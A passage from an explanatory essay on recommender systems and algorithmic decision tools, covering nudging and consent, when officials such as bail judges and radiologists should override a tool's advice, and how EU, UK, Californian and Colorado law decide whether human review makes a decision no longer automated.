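Yeung objects to how such guidance works as well as to what it is for. She argues that many nudges exploit mental shortcuts to bypass people's reasoning, and so fail to respect their ability to make up their own minds. This would be wrong even if the nudge led to a good choice. It is worse when the designer's interests differ from theirs and when they can't see what the system has left out.

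Yeung's main example is an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether the emotions they saw affected what they posted. Facebook claimed that the users had consented by accepting its terms of service. She thinks this kind of consent fails. One study estimated that a person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies they accept. Short notices leave out what people need to know, and complete ones are too much to take in. Companies also find new uses for data that they couldn't have described when they collected it.

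Even someone who reads and accepts a privacy policy has agreed only to the use of her data. Yeung argues that deception needs separate, specific consent. She imagines Facebook notifying users that its algorithm will encourage them to favour the candidates the company prefers. A person who reads this notice and keeps using Facebook might count as having consented, but most people wouldn't read it.

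Some evidence suggests that notice fails even when people read it. In the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, telling people that the assistant was biased did not reduce its effect on their opinions. One set of experiments on writing assistants can't settle the question for news feeds, but it suggests that people can know about an influence without being able to resist it.

One reply is that somebody always has to arrange the options. A cafeteria must put something at the front of the counter, and a feed must show some post first. Even a newest-first feed favours people who post often. Yeung accepts that people always choose within a context, and in the liberal tradition she discusses, someone who takes the last seat in a bar does no wrong by reducing your options. A feed with no influence is therefore impossible, but it doesn't follow that every arrangement is equally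 acceptable. A manager who must put some dish first can still be wrong to choose the one most likely to make customers overeat.

Another reply is that users benefit. Mills (2022) points out in *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* that a nudge that treats everybody alike will help some people and harm others. A speed hump slows ambulances as well as commuters, and a version that spared ambulances would be better for the public. Personalised guidance can make such distinctions, and most drivers would presumably prefer a navigation app to a fixed sign.

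How well this reply works depends on what the system is designed to achieve. A navigation app is designed to give a driver the quick journey she wants. A company that earns money from advertising wants people to stay on its site, but they may not be glad afterwards that they did. The 28.90% rise in podcast plays shows that the recommendations attracted people, but not that listeners were better off. Yeung compares such services to the American gambling industry, which designs its machines to give players what they want. The comparison is probably too harsh for podcasts, and she doesn't measure how strongly these systems affect people.

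Mills also questions whether a hypernudge is a new kind of nudge. He proposes that it is a system of ordinary nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback. Personalisation doesn't make it new, since a short script can send students different text reminders depending on how much of a form they have completed. On his view, Google Maps differs from the text reminders in how quickly it changes and how much data it uses.

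This makes the concept clearer, but it doesn't resolve Yeung's worry. By the usual definition, a nudge must be easy and cheap to avoid. Suppose a service makes 200 video suggestions a day, each of which takes two seconds to dismiss. Each is easy to avoid, but dismissing them all takes nearly seven minutes, and the service learns from every refusal how to make the next suggestion more tempting. Mills himself lists avoiding and understanding nudges among the burdens such systems may place on people.

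### A feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires online platforms to explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, the main parameters that determine what they recommend and any options users have for changing them. The largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour.

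Most of Yeung's objections to notices also apply to the duty to explain. An explanation may help researchers and journalists more than ordinary users, who would have to find and read it. It also has to describe a complicated system that keeps changing. According to the account Yeung cites, Facebook's feed used thousands of factors in 2015, and its engineers changed the algorithm two or three times a week. Even an accurate list of the main parameters may not be enough for a person to work out why she saw one post and missed another.

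The alternative feed is a stronger remedy because it changes what people see. But the Act doesn't require platforms to make it the default, so its effect depends on how many people switch. Indirect evidence suggests that few will. Yeung cites research showing that defaults and website design easily sway people's choices about privacy, and people are less likely to use a setting they have to look for. A count of those who have switched would be much better evidence than this inference from how people treat other settings.

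Even an exact count of the users who switch would not explain why the others stay. If 3% switch, the other 97% may like the personalised feed or may not know that they have a choice. A platform could find out by asking a random group of users to pick a feed, with neither option selected in advance. Low uptake would mostly reflect what people want if 5% of this group chose the feed without profiling, but would mostly reflect the default if 40% did.

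Switching feeds doesn't necessarily take a person out of the feedback loop either. A feed that shows everyone the most popular posts uses no profile of her, but it still learns from choices that earlier rankings influenced. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, ranking by popularity made people most alike overall. A newest-first feed avoids the problem because clicks don't affect the order, but she may have to scroll past more uninteresting posts.

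Both remedies are for people who use a platform. A resident of South and the household ranked 350th have no feed to switch. They also can't correct the records by choosing differently, because the records depend on where the police patrol and which files the officer opens.

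## When is it better to follow the recommendation?

A program trained on distorted records may still be right more often than the officer who uses it. If so, an office that encourages her to trust her own judgment will make more mistakes. Losing rent money harms a family just as much whether the mistake came from an officer's hunch or a bad score.

A person using a recommendation program can't follow it in general and override it only when it is wrong, because she can't see when it is wrong, only that she disagrees with it. If the program is the better judge, their disagreements are more often due to her mistakes than to the program's.

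### When an override helps

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether a household has received too much, and assume that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. When the officer and the program disagree, exactly one of them is right. So she should override only if, given the disagreement and everything else she knows about the case, she is more likely to be right than the program:

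P(officer is right | they disagree) > 1/2

Suppose someone later determines the right answer in 100 cases. The officer and the program were both right in 60, only the program in 20, only the officer in 10, and neither in 10. They disagreed in 30 cases, and her results depend on which answer she chose in those.

| What the officer does when they disagree | Right in the 30 disagreements | Right in all 100 cases |
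|---|---|---|
| Always follows the program | 20 | 80 |
| Always keeps her own answer | 10 | 70 |
| Overrides half of the time, at random | 15 | 75 |
| Overrides 15 times, 7 of them rightly | 19 | 79 |
| Overrides only when she is right | 30 | 90 |

The fourth row shows the officer from the earlier example on reliance. When she and the program disagree, the program is right twice as often as she is, so to do better than it she has to be more than twice as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right. She overrides it in 70% of the disagreements where it is wrong and 40% of those where it is right, which isn't quite enough. If she cut the 40% to 30%, she would get 81 cases right.

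She is less accurate than the program, but she is right in 10 cases where it is wrong. As the last row shows, she would get those cases wrong if she always deferred.

This argument for deference assumes that the tool is more accurate than the person using it, which an office needs to check. According to *Psychological AI*, American courts have consulted the risk tool COMPAS for more than a million defendants, but it predicts no better than online workers with little or no experience of the task.

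### Bail judges who override

Bail is a good test because the decision depends largely on a prediction. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with an algorithm that predicted what defendants would do if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites that work as showing that an algorithm can do substantially better than a judge working alone. It then examines whether judges who see an algorithm's advice improve on it when they depart from it.

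The study covered 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. A tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

A lenient judge may override many recommendations to detain without thinking that the tool has ranked anyone wrongly. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, the researchers asked what would have happened if the court had released the 85% with the lowest scores. Some of those people were in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The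 researchers used those judges' results to estimate the missing outcomes.

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though this figure has a standard error of 14 points. The 90% estimate remained in the version of the paper that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

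It is odd that experienced judges did worse than chance, which means the people they detained were on average safer than the people they released. Money bail may be part of the reason, because it makes release depend partly on who can pay, and the weaker judges set it more often. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. They detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which the defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

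The other 10% of judges beat the tool. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of facts the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The two groups didn't differ in years of experience, though former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

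A court might want to let only its best judges override recommendations, but even with more than three years of cases, the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. Pressuring every judge may not help much either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges up for reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but misconduct changed little.

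*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, a 2020 study, found that the ability to detect when a model would be helpful was closely associated with the ability to forecast accurately. If that holds for officials, those who are bad at a task, and so most need a program's advice, would also tend to be bad at telling when to reject it.

### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

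A person who has information the tool lacks won't necessarily combine it well with the tool's recommendation. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays of past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI tool's predictions based only on the X-ray, or both. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

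The tool dates from 2019, but it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards them but became no more accurate on average. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The researchers calculated that ideally combining a radiologist's judgment with the tool's prediction would have been more accurate than using the tool alone, so the radiologists had useful information that they failed to combine with its predictions.

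Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the tool's evidence only about a quarter of its face value, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at.

The second mistake can do harm even when the tool is reasonable. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow on the X-ray leads a radiologist to put this patient's chance at 40%. The tool also estimates 40%, based on the same shadow, so she has learned almost nothing new. But if she treats the two estimates as independent, each multiplies the odds of disease by six, and together they raise the chance from 10% to 80%. Even if she gives the tool's estimate only a quarter of its full weight, she ends up at about 51% and may order treatment that she otherwise wouldn't have.

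This fits the results, in which predictions helped when the tool was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a hospital would do best to give most cases either to the tool alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the tool's prediction. This conclusion assumes that radiologists keep making the same two mistakes. If training could correct those mistakes, many more cases would be worth giving to a radiologist who sees the prediction.

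### Many experiments together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

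The same team has since reviewed studies of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

A benefits officer who uses a program's recommendations may make better decisions than the officer would alone, but worse ones than the program would alone. An office that measures only the improvement over the officer alone will conclude that its arrangement works.

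The second result may be slightly too pessimistic. In a small experiment, whichever of the two scores higher alone does so partly through luck, which sets an unfairly high standard for the combination. The 171 comparisons also come from a minority of the experiments, and those experiments may not be typical. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably provides little evidence about the latest models. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work.

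Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different parts of a task. This agrees with the radiology study, but it is only a correlation, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways.

### Mistakes that cost different amounts

The condition for a useful override changes if one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the program recommends cutting a payment, and wrongly cutting it does five times as much harm as wrongly leaving it alone. If the officer disagrees and her chance of being right is p, following the program has an expected harm of 5p and overriding it has an expected harm of 1 − p, so she should override whenever p is more than one in six.

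If all 30 disagreements in the earlier example were of this kind, following the program every time would produce 10 wrongful cuts, for a total harm of 50. Overriding it every time would produce 20 overpayments, for a total harm of 20. She would do much less harm by overriding, though her accuracy would fall from 80% to 70%.

But if the program recommends too many cuts for this reason, the office can raise the score at which the program recommends one. That would be more reliable than expecting every officer to make the same correction in her head. It would also require the office to state how much worse it thinks one mistake is than the other. The radiologists made such a judgment implicitly, and the typical radiologist's decisions treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed condition.

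### Facts and aims outside the score

A fact the tool never received is often the best reason to override it, provided that the fact matters. For example, a cloudy area on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough, which the image doesn't show, makes an infection more likely. In the bail study, by contrast, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which didn't predict misconduct particularly well. The officer also needs to know what the program has already counted. If a household scored high because of its long history of overpayments, she shouldn't raise her estimate again when she reads about that history in the file.

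Accuracy also matters less when an official has aims beyond what the tool predicts. Judges in the bail study could lawfully consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, so a tool that predicted those risks better did most of their job better. The result held when the researchers counted only violent arrests, or weighted each offence by its cost to society. The finding should not be extended to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once. For example, better predictions could not show that Virginia's judges were wrong to treat youth as a reason for leniency.

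Even in bail, the tool doesn't predict exactly what the court cares about. The data record arrests rather than crimes, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. A judge who looks inaccurate by arrest data may sometimes have made the better decision.

### The same mistake in thousands of cases

A system's accuracy doesn't show whether it will repeat its mistakes. Suppose 10,000 households ask for a decision, and officers would get 30% wrong while a program would get 20% wrong. Each household that gets a wrong decision asks again with the same facts. If officers make their mistakes independently, a second officer corrects 70% of the 3,000 errors, leaving 900 households with a wrong decision. The program gives the same answer to the same facts, so all 2,000 of its errors remain.

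Real officers share training, rules and prejudices, so their errors aren't independent and the true difference would be smaller. A program's mistakes may also fall mostly on one group, such as self-employed people with irregular incomes, who can't get a different answer elsewhere. But once someone finds such a mistake, the office can correct it for everyone.

Differences between officials are also unfair. Release rates in the bail study ranged from just above 70% for the strictest judge to over 95% for the most lenient, although chance largely determined which judge each defendant saw. A defendant's freedom could depend on the shift in which the police arrested him. Following one tool would remove much of that luck, but any flaw in the tool would then affect every case.

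### The claim to be heard

A claimant may have a complaint even if the decision was correct. If the office cuts her payment without anyone considering her explanation, she can reasonably say that it ignored her. Her complaint is partly about accuracy, because her explanation may contain a fact the program lacks. But she may also think that an office with power over her income owes her an answer to what she has said, which a more accurate program wouldn't give her.

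One argument for following the program is that most people would rather have the right decision than a hearing followed by the wrong one. That is probably true when the program is much more accurate than the officer. But the officer doesn't always have to choose between accuracy and hearings. She can follow the program in routine cases and spend the time she saves on people who dispute the result.

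Giving a judge the final say also doesn't ensure that the defendant will be heard. Judges in the bail study generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The defendant appeared by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. Most of those judges could have followed the tool's recommendations more often without listening to defendants any less.

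## When does the law treat a recommendation as the decision?

Every defendant in the bail study formally got a human decision, even though the judges had mostly made up their minds before the hearing. Several laws give people rights against automated decisions, so lawmakers have had to define how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated. Their definitions differ enough that the same hiring decision can be covered in Denver and exempt in Los Angeles.

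Suppose a private company uses an outside vendor's software to score job applicants from 0 to 100. A recruiter there sees that one man scored 38, interviews him for half an hour anyway, and rejects him. She had the authority to hire him. Neither she nor anyone else knows whether she would have rejected him without the score.

### Europe's word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

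If "solely" is read literally, Article 22 doesn't cover the recruiter's decision, because she interviewed the man before deciding. But European data protection authorities warned in guidelines revised in 2018 that a company can't avoid the article by adding token human review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score but kept the weightings secret, and argued that the banks made the decisions. If the court had accepted that argument, neither company would have had to explain the refusal properly,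 because Article 22 of the GDPR wouldn't have applied to SCHUFA and the bank didn't know how the score worked.

After this judgment, it matters how much the score determined the outcome, as well as whether a person took part. The German court that referred the case had observed that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. For the recruiter, the equivalent evidence would be her record with other low scorers. If she has interviewed 50 people who scored below 40 and hired none, she may be drawing strongly on the score, but they may also have been weak applicants who interviewed badly. The judgment didn't define "strongly". It also concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so its implications are less clear for an employer that runs its own software.

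In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when companies may automate decisions, but it kept the word "solely".

The EU's AI Act can apply to hiring software even when a recruiter interviews the applicants and makes the final decision. The Act regulates certain tools according to their purpose, and its list of high-risk uses includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that don't materially influence decisions, so a program that only sorts applications by date might be exempt. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and scoring applicants on their personal data is almost certainly profiling.

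Her role matters more under Article 14, which requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Her employer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Being aware of the bias may not help much, though, judging by the flight simulator and autocomplete experiments. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

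### "Meaningful" involvement in Britain

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

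The new wording makes it harder for a company to rely on a token reviewer, but the Act also loosens the limits on automated decisions. A company can generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if it informs people and lets them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

Under the UK regulator's guidance on AI, reviewers must weigh a recommendation alongside other factors, not just apply it routinely, and must have the authority and competence to go against it. The recruiter probably meets this standard, since she spent half an hour gathering evidence that the software didn't have. She might not if the interview was a formality, for instance because her manager had told her never to hire anyone who scored below 40.

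In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, so the British test may change again.

### California and the federal government

California adopted its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *California Leads The Way In Consumer-Facing AI Regulation*, the rules cover technology that uses personal information and computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking".

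Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

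If the recruiter does all of this, the software falls outside the rules and the man gets no rights under them, even if the score changed her mind. The test covers what she knew, did and was allowed to do, but not how much the score influenced her. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment would arguably have passed it, even though they mostly gave the wrong rating after a wrong suggestion.

If she fails the test, the company has to tell applicants about the software before using it. It must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. But there is an exception for tools that only assess whether someone can do the job, if they work for that purpose and don't discriminate unlawfully. Many smaller companies are exempt because the rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households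 a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

American federal agencies use another test, from an April 2025 memorandum by the White House budget office (M-25-21). An AI system is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

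If the recruiter worked for a federal agency, the system's classification as high-impact would therefore depend on whether the score was a principal basis for the rejection or mattered little compared with the interview. The agency makes that classification itself, and it has an incentive to describe the score as a minor factor because high-impact systems need testing, an impact assessment and continued monitoring.

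### Applicants nobody interviews

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gives the example of an employer that uses software to choose ten of 87 applicants for interview. If nobody reads the other 77 applications, no human was involved in rejecting those applicants, however carefully the recruiter considers the ten.

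California's test should therefore cover the 77 even if it doesn't cover the ten. The European and British tests probably would too, unless someone seriously reviewed the applications the software had put below the cut-off. A company can truthfully say that a recruiter interviews everyone it hires even if nobody reviews the applicants it rejects.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) reports that under Colorado's adopted rules, a tool may count as influencing a decision if its output filters, organises or narrows the information the decision-maker considers. The law firm gives the example of a manager who receives several hundred applications in ranked order and mainly interviews the people at the top.

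### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, enacted in May 2026, replaced a 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. It gives a company duties if an automated output "materially influences" a decision about matters such as jobs, housing, credit or health care. To count, the output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or otherwise changing how the company decides.

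The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that the Colorado law has no general exception for decisions that a human reviews. This is the main difference from California, where the rules don't cover the software if human involvement is adequate.

But influence is hard to prove, so the Department of Law presumes it under the rules it adopted on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. The presumption applies if the software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews that output before or while making the decision.

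One of the official examples, which Staney also describes, closely resembles the recruiter's case. A manager reviews work samples and talks to all the applicants, but can also see how the software scored them. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores while deciding.

The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the manager independently analysed substantial information other than the score. Evidence that she had enough time, expertise and authority to do so also helps. The employer in the example can probably meet this standard if there is evidence of the manager's review, but an employer can't meet it if the manager hired the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

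So the employer's case may depend on the recruiter's notes. If she recorded the man's answers and her reasons for rejecting him, the employer has a good chance of rebutting the presumption. Many employers would have no such records. Staney writes that in 20 years in the industry he can't remember anyone asking recruiters to show how they had decided, though employers tracked how fast they worked.

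### Is the presumption fair?

Business groups objected to the earlier October draft, in which the presumption applied if the decision-maker had reviewed an output about the person and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that this "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption would apply to a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion on independent grounds. He also argued that it penalised accuracy, presumably because good reviewers will often agree with a good tool.

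He is right that agreement doesn't show deference. If officers agree with a program in 95 cases but would have made the same decision without it in 85 of them, as in the earlier example, presuming that the program influenced all 95 decisions would be wrong in 85 cases.

But someone has to bear the burden of proof, and the employer is in a much better position to bear it. The applicant can't know what the recruiter read or how long she spent on it. The consequences of a mistake also differ. An employer wrongly presumed to have been influenced has to send a notice and perhaps review a decision, but this is not a finding of discrimination. An applicant who is wrongly left out may never learn that there was a score.

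As Staney quotes the adopted rule, the presumption seems to apply once the recruiter has seen the score, and the outcome no longer has to match it. A decision that goes against the score is now one way to rebut the presumption. This partly answers Crenshaw, since the presumption applies whether or not the recruiter agrees with the software. However, the rule could encourage employers to collect a few overrides as proof of independence, whether or not these improve the decisions.

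According to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing* (2026), the August proposal would have let an employer rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. Laboratory researchers use the same method. Such a record is better evidence than a claim to have thought independently because it is much harder to produce after the fact.

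The Department also had to decide how small a factor must be before it no longer counts. One option in August was to ignore only factors with a trifling, trivial or incidental effect. The Department chose the other option. In the October draft, that option used the phrase "significantly larger role", which apparently compares the output with everything else that went into the decision. If a score counts for 20% of a decision and an interview for 80%, the first option would cover the score, but the second might not.

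Crenshaw wanted the Department to exclude tools that only apply a fixed rule that people have set, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence, because he argued that these tools exercise no discretion. That is reasonable when a person has deliberately chosen a simple rule. It is less convincing when the rule is "reject anyone who scores below 40", because the discretion then lies in how the software produces the score.

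### What Colorado leaves out

The law probably wouldn't cover the benefits officer. Its list of covered areas includes public benefits, but Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department wrote in its October cover letter that the law doesn't apply to state and local governments. The Department encouraged them to comply voluntarily. The law might still cover a private company that makes decisions about such benefits.

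The law also excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review. If a manager asks a program to summarise an applicant's file, the summary might mention four weaknesses but leave out the strongest part of the applicant's record. The program may well be exempt because it gives no score or recommendation. Yet the autocomplete experiments suggest that a one-sided selection of points can change people's minds.

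It is also uncertain when the law will have any practical effect. It comes into force on 1 January 2027, but Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reported on 27 November that the adopted rules still needed a formal opinion from the Attorney General and would become final 20 days after publication.

The AI company xAI has also challenged the law in federal court. The company has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask the court to block the law. Under a court order, the Attorney General can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and it gives applicants no new right to sue. Companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

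### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Colorado has one of the most detailed definitions of "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision and consider the relevant primary evidence available. She must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it, and she must not "default to the system output".

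A company can document most of this. The last requirement is difficult to document because the record looks the same whether the reviewer defaulted to the software or agreed with it for good reasons, and the reviewer herself may not know which she did.

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they assume abilities people mostly lack. He also argued that such policies make faulty tools look legitimate. An agency that can't show its tool is accurate can point to the officer who checks it. She may then be blamed for errors she had little power to prevent, a position Elish called a "moral crumple zone". A legal test that exempts a tool once someone reviews its output gives agencies more reason to rely on a reviewer, because hiring one may be cheaper than fixing the tool.

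He proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using any algorithm for that kind of decision and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after democratic review and approval of that justification and evidence.

For the benefits office, this might mean running a trial first. Suppose the program wrongly recommended cutting payments for 100 households, and officers who saw its advice stopped 40 of the cuts. The office could count their review as some protection, but it would have to defend a system that let 60 wrongful cuts through. Under most of the legal tests described here, it could instead state only that a trained officer reviewed every case.

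The proposal is better than assuming that oversight works. But a short trial before launch would miss habits that develop over months of use, so the office would have to repeat the trial. The proposal is also harder to apply to a private employer, which doesn't answer to voters, though a legislature could still demand the evidence. Approval in advance also doesn't help a household when an approved program makes a mistake in its case.

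That last problem is a good reason to keep human review as well. The screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow scores that a database fault had made wrong, and a committee approving the tool's design might never have found that fault. About a tenth of the bail judges did better than their tool. A person can also hear a fact that isn't in any database. This is all consistent with Green's proposal, which requires evidence that reviewers help but doesn't get rid of them.

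### The right to contest

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that the central question is whether the person being judged has room to understand, question and reshape the decision. Ji objects that research on oversight mostly examines whether the judge, doctor, caseworker or recruiter uses good judgment with the AI's help.

On this view, even if the recruiter passes every test above, the man who scored 38 could still have a complaint. He may not know that he had a score, what it was based on or how to challenge it. The company may take his silence as acceptance. Ji warns that people who comply with a system or don't appeal can appear to have made a choice when the system had already set the terms.

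Ji also thinks that appeals often come too late for another reason. By the time a rejected applicant can ask what would have raised his score, someone has already fixed what counts as a good result. A person choosing a career may need to question that target as well. This is persuasive for decisions that shape a whole life, but a legal right of appeal could not easily provide that opportunity in ordinary hiring.

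Some of the laws give the man part of what Ji wants. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions under Article 22 are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough. The AI Act also provides for an explanation of the AI's role in certain high-risk decisions, even when those decisions aren't solely automated.

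Colorado requires the employer to explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language within 30 days of rejecting him. In the August draft, one acceptable explanation was that the employer had given the automated score the same weight as the interviewers' scores, but a reference to "internal standards or policies" was not specific enough. He can also ask to see and correct his data, and to have a person reconsider the decision. According to Staney, the employer must confirm a request for review within 10 days and complete the review within 45, without AI assistance.

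These deadlines may be too long for a review to get him the job. If the employer takes 30 days to explain the rejection and he asks for a review immediately, the result may not arrive until 75 days after the rejection, when the employer has probably hired someone else.

The employer can also refuse a review that isn't "commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists the factors as potential harm to the consumer, cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company must support a refusal with specific evidence, so it can't refuse automatically. But a company with thousands of rejected applicants and two recruiters might have a plausible case.

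How much he can challenge depends on what he can see. He has a right to correct wrong facts, but not a prediction or score. The October draft required employers to disclose the score itself on request. Crenshaw wanted them to disclose only the categories of data behind it, because people might use scores to work out how a model operates.

That is a serious concern for a fraud detector, which criminals can test repeatedly, but less so when a man submits a single job application. If he learns only that the software used his "employment history", he can't tell that it recorded a two-year gap he never had. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on the rules, similarly argues that people need to be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong before they can object to it.

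Even a well-designed right to contest won't help people who don't use it. Suppose an employer wrongly rejects 20 applicants and 5% of them ask for a review, the rate at which Cigna expected patients to appeal. Only one applicant gets a second chance. The other 19 depend on the quality of the software and the first recruiter. Ji's argument is therefore a reason to add a right to contest, but not to neglect the first recruiter's review.

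The table applies each test to the man who scored 38.

| Law | When the recommendation counts | The recruiter who interviews him and follows the score | What follows if it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The decision is based solely on automated processing | Probably exempt, if the interview could have changed the result | A ban with exceptions, and usually rights to human intervention and to contest |
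| GDPR after SCHUFA | The company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it | Depends on how far a low score settles the outcome | Article 22 applies to the vendor's scoring |
| EU AI Act | The tool has a listed high-risk use and doesn't qualify for an exemption | Covered, whatever the recruiter does | Duties on design, oversight and explanation; high-risk duties for recruitment from December 2027 |
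| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | There is no meaningful human involvement | Probably exempt, unless the interview was a formality | Information, human intervention and a right to contest |
| California | Nobody with the knowledge and authority to change the decision analyses the output and other relevant information | Exempt if she does all of this | Notice, and an opt-out or appeal, with exceptions for some hiring tools |
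| Colorado | The output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome | Presumed covered because she saw the score; her notes may rebut this | Notice, an explanation, correction of facts, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| US federal memorandum | The output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Applies only if she works for a federal agency, and then depends on the weight of the score | Testing, an impact assessment and monitoring |

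## What helps people judge for themselves?

The recruiter can satisfy most of these legal tests by weighing the evidence for herself before she rejects anyone. Whether she does depends partly on how her employer arranges the work. Researchers have tried changing when people see advice, what comes with it, and which cases include it. Employers can also change the workload and paperwork, but researchers have studied those changes much less.

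### Before the advice

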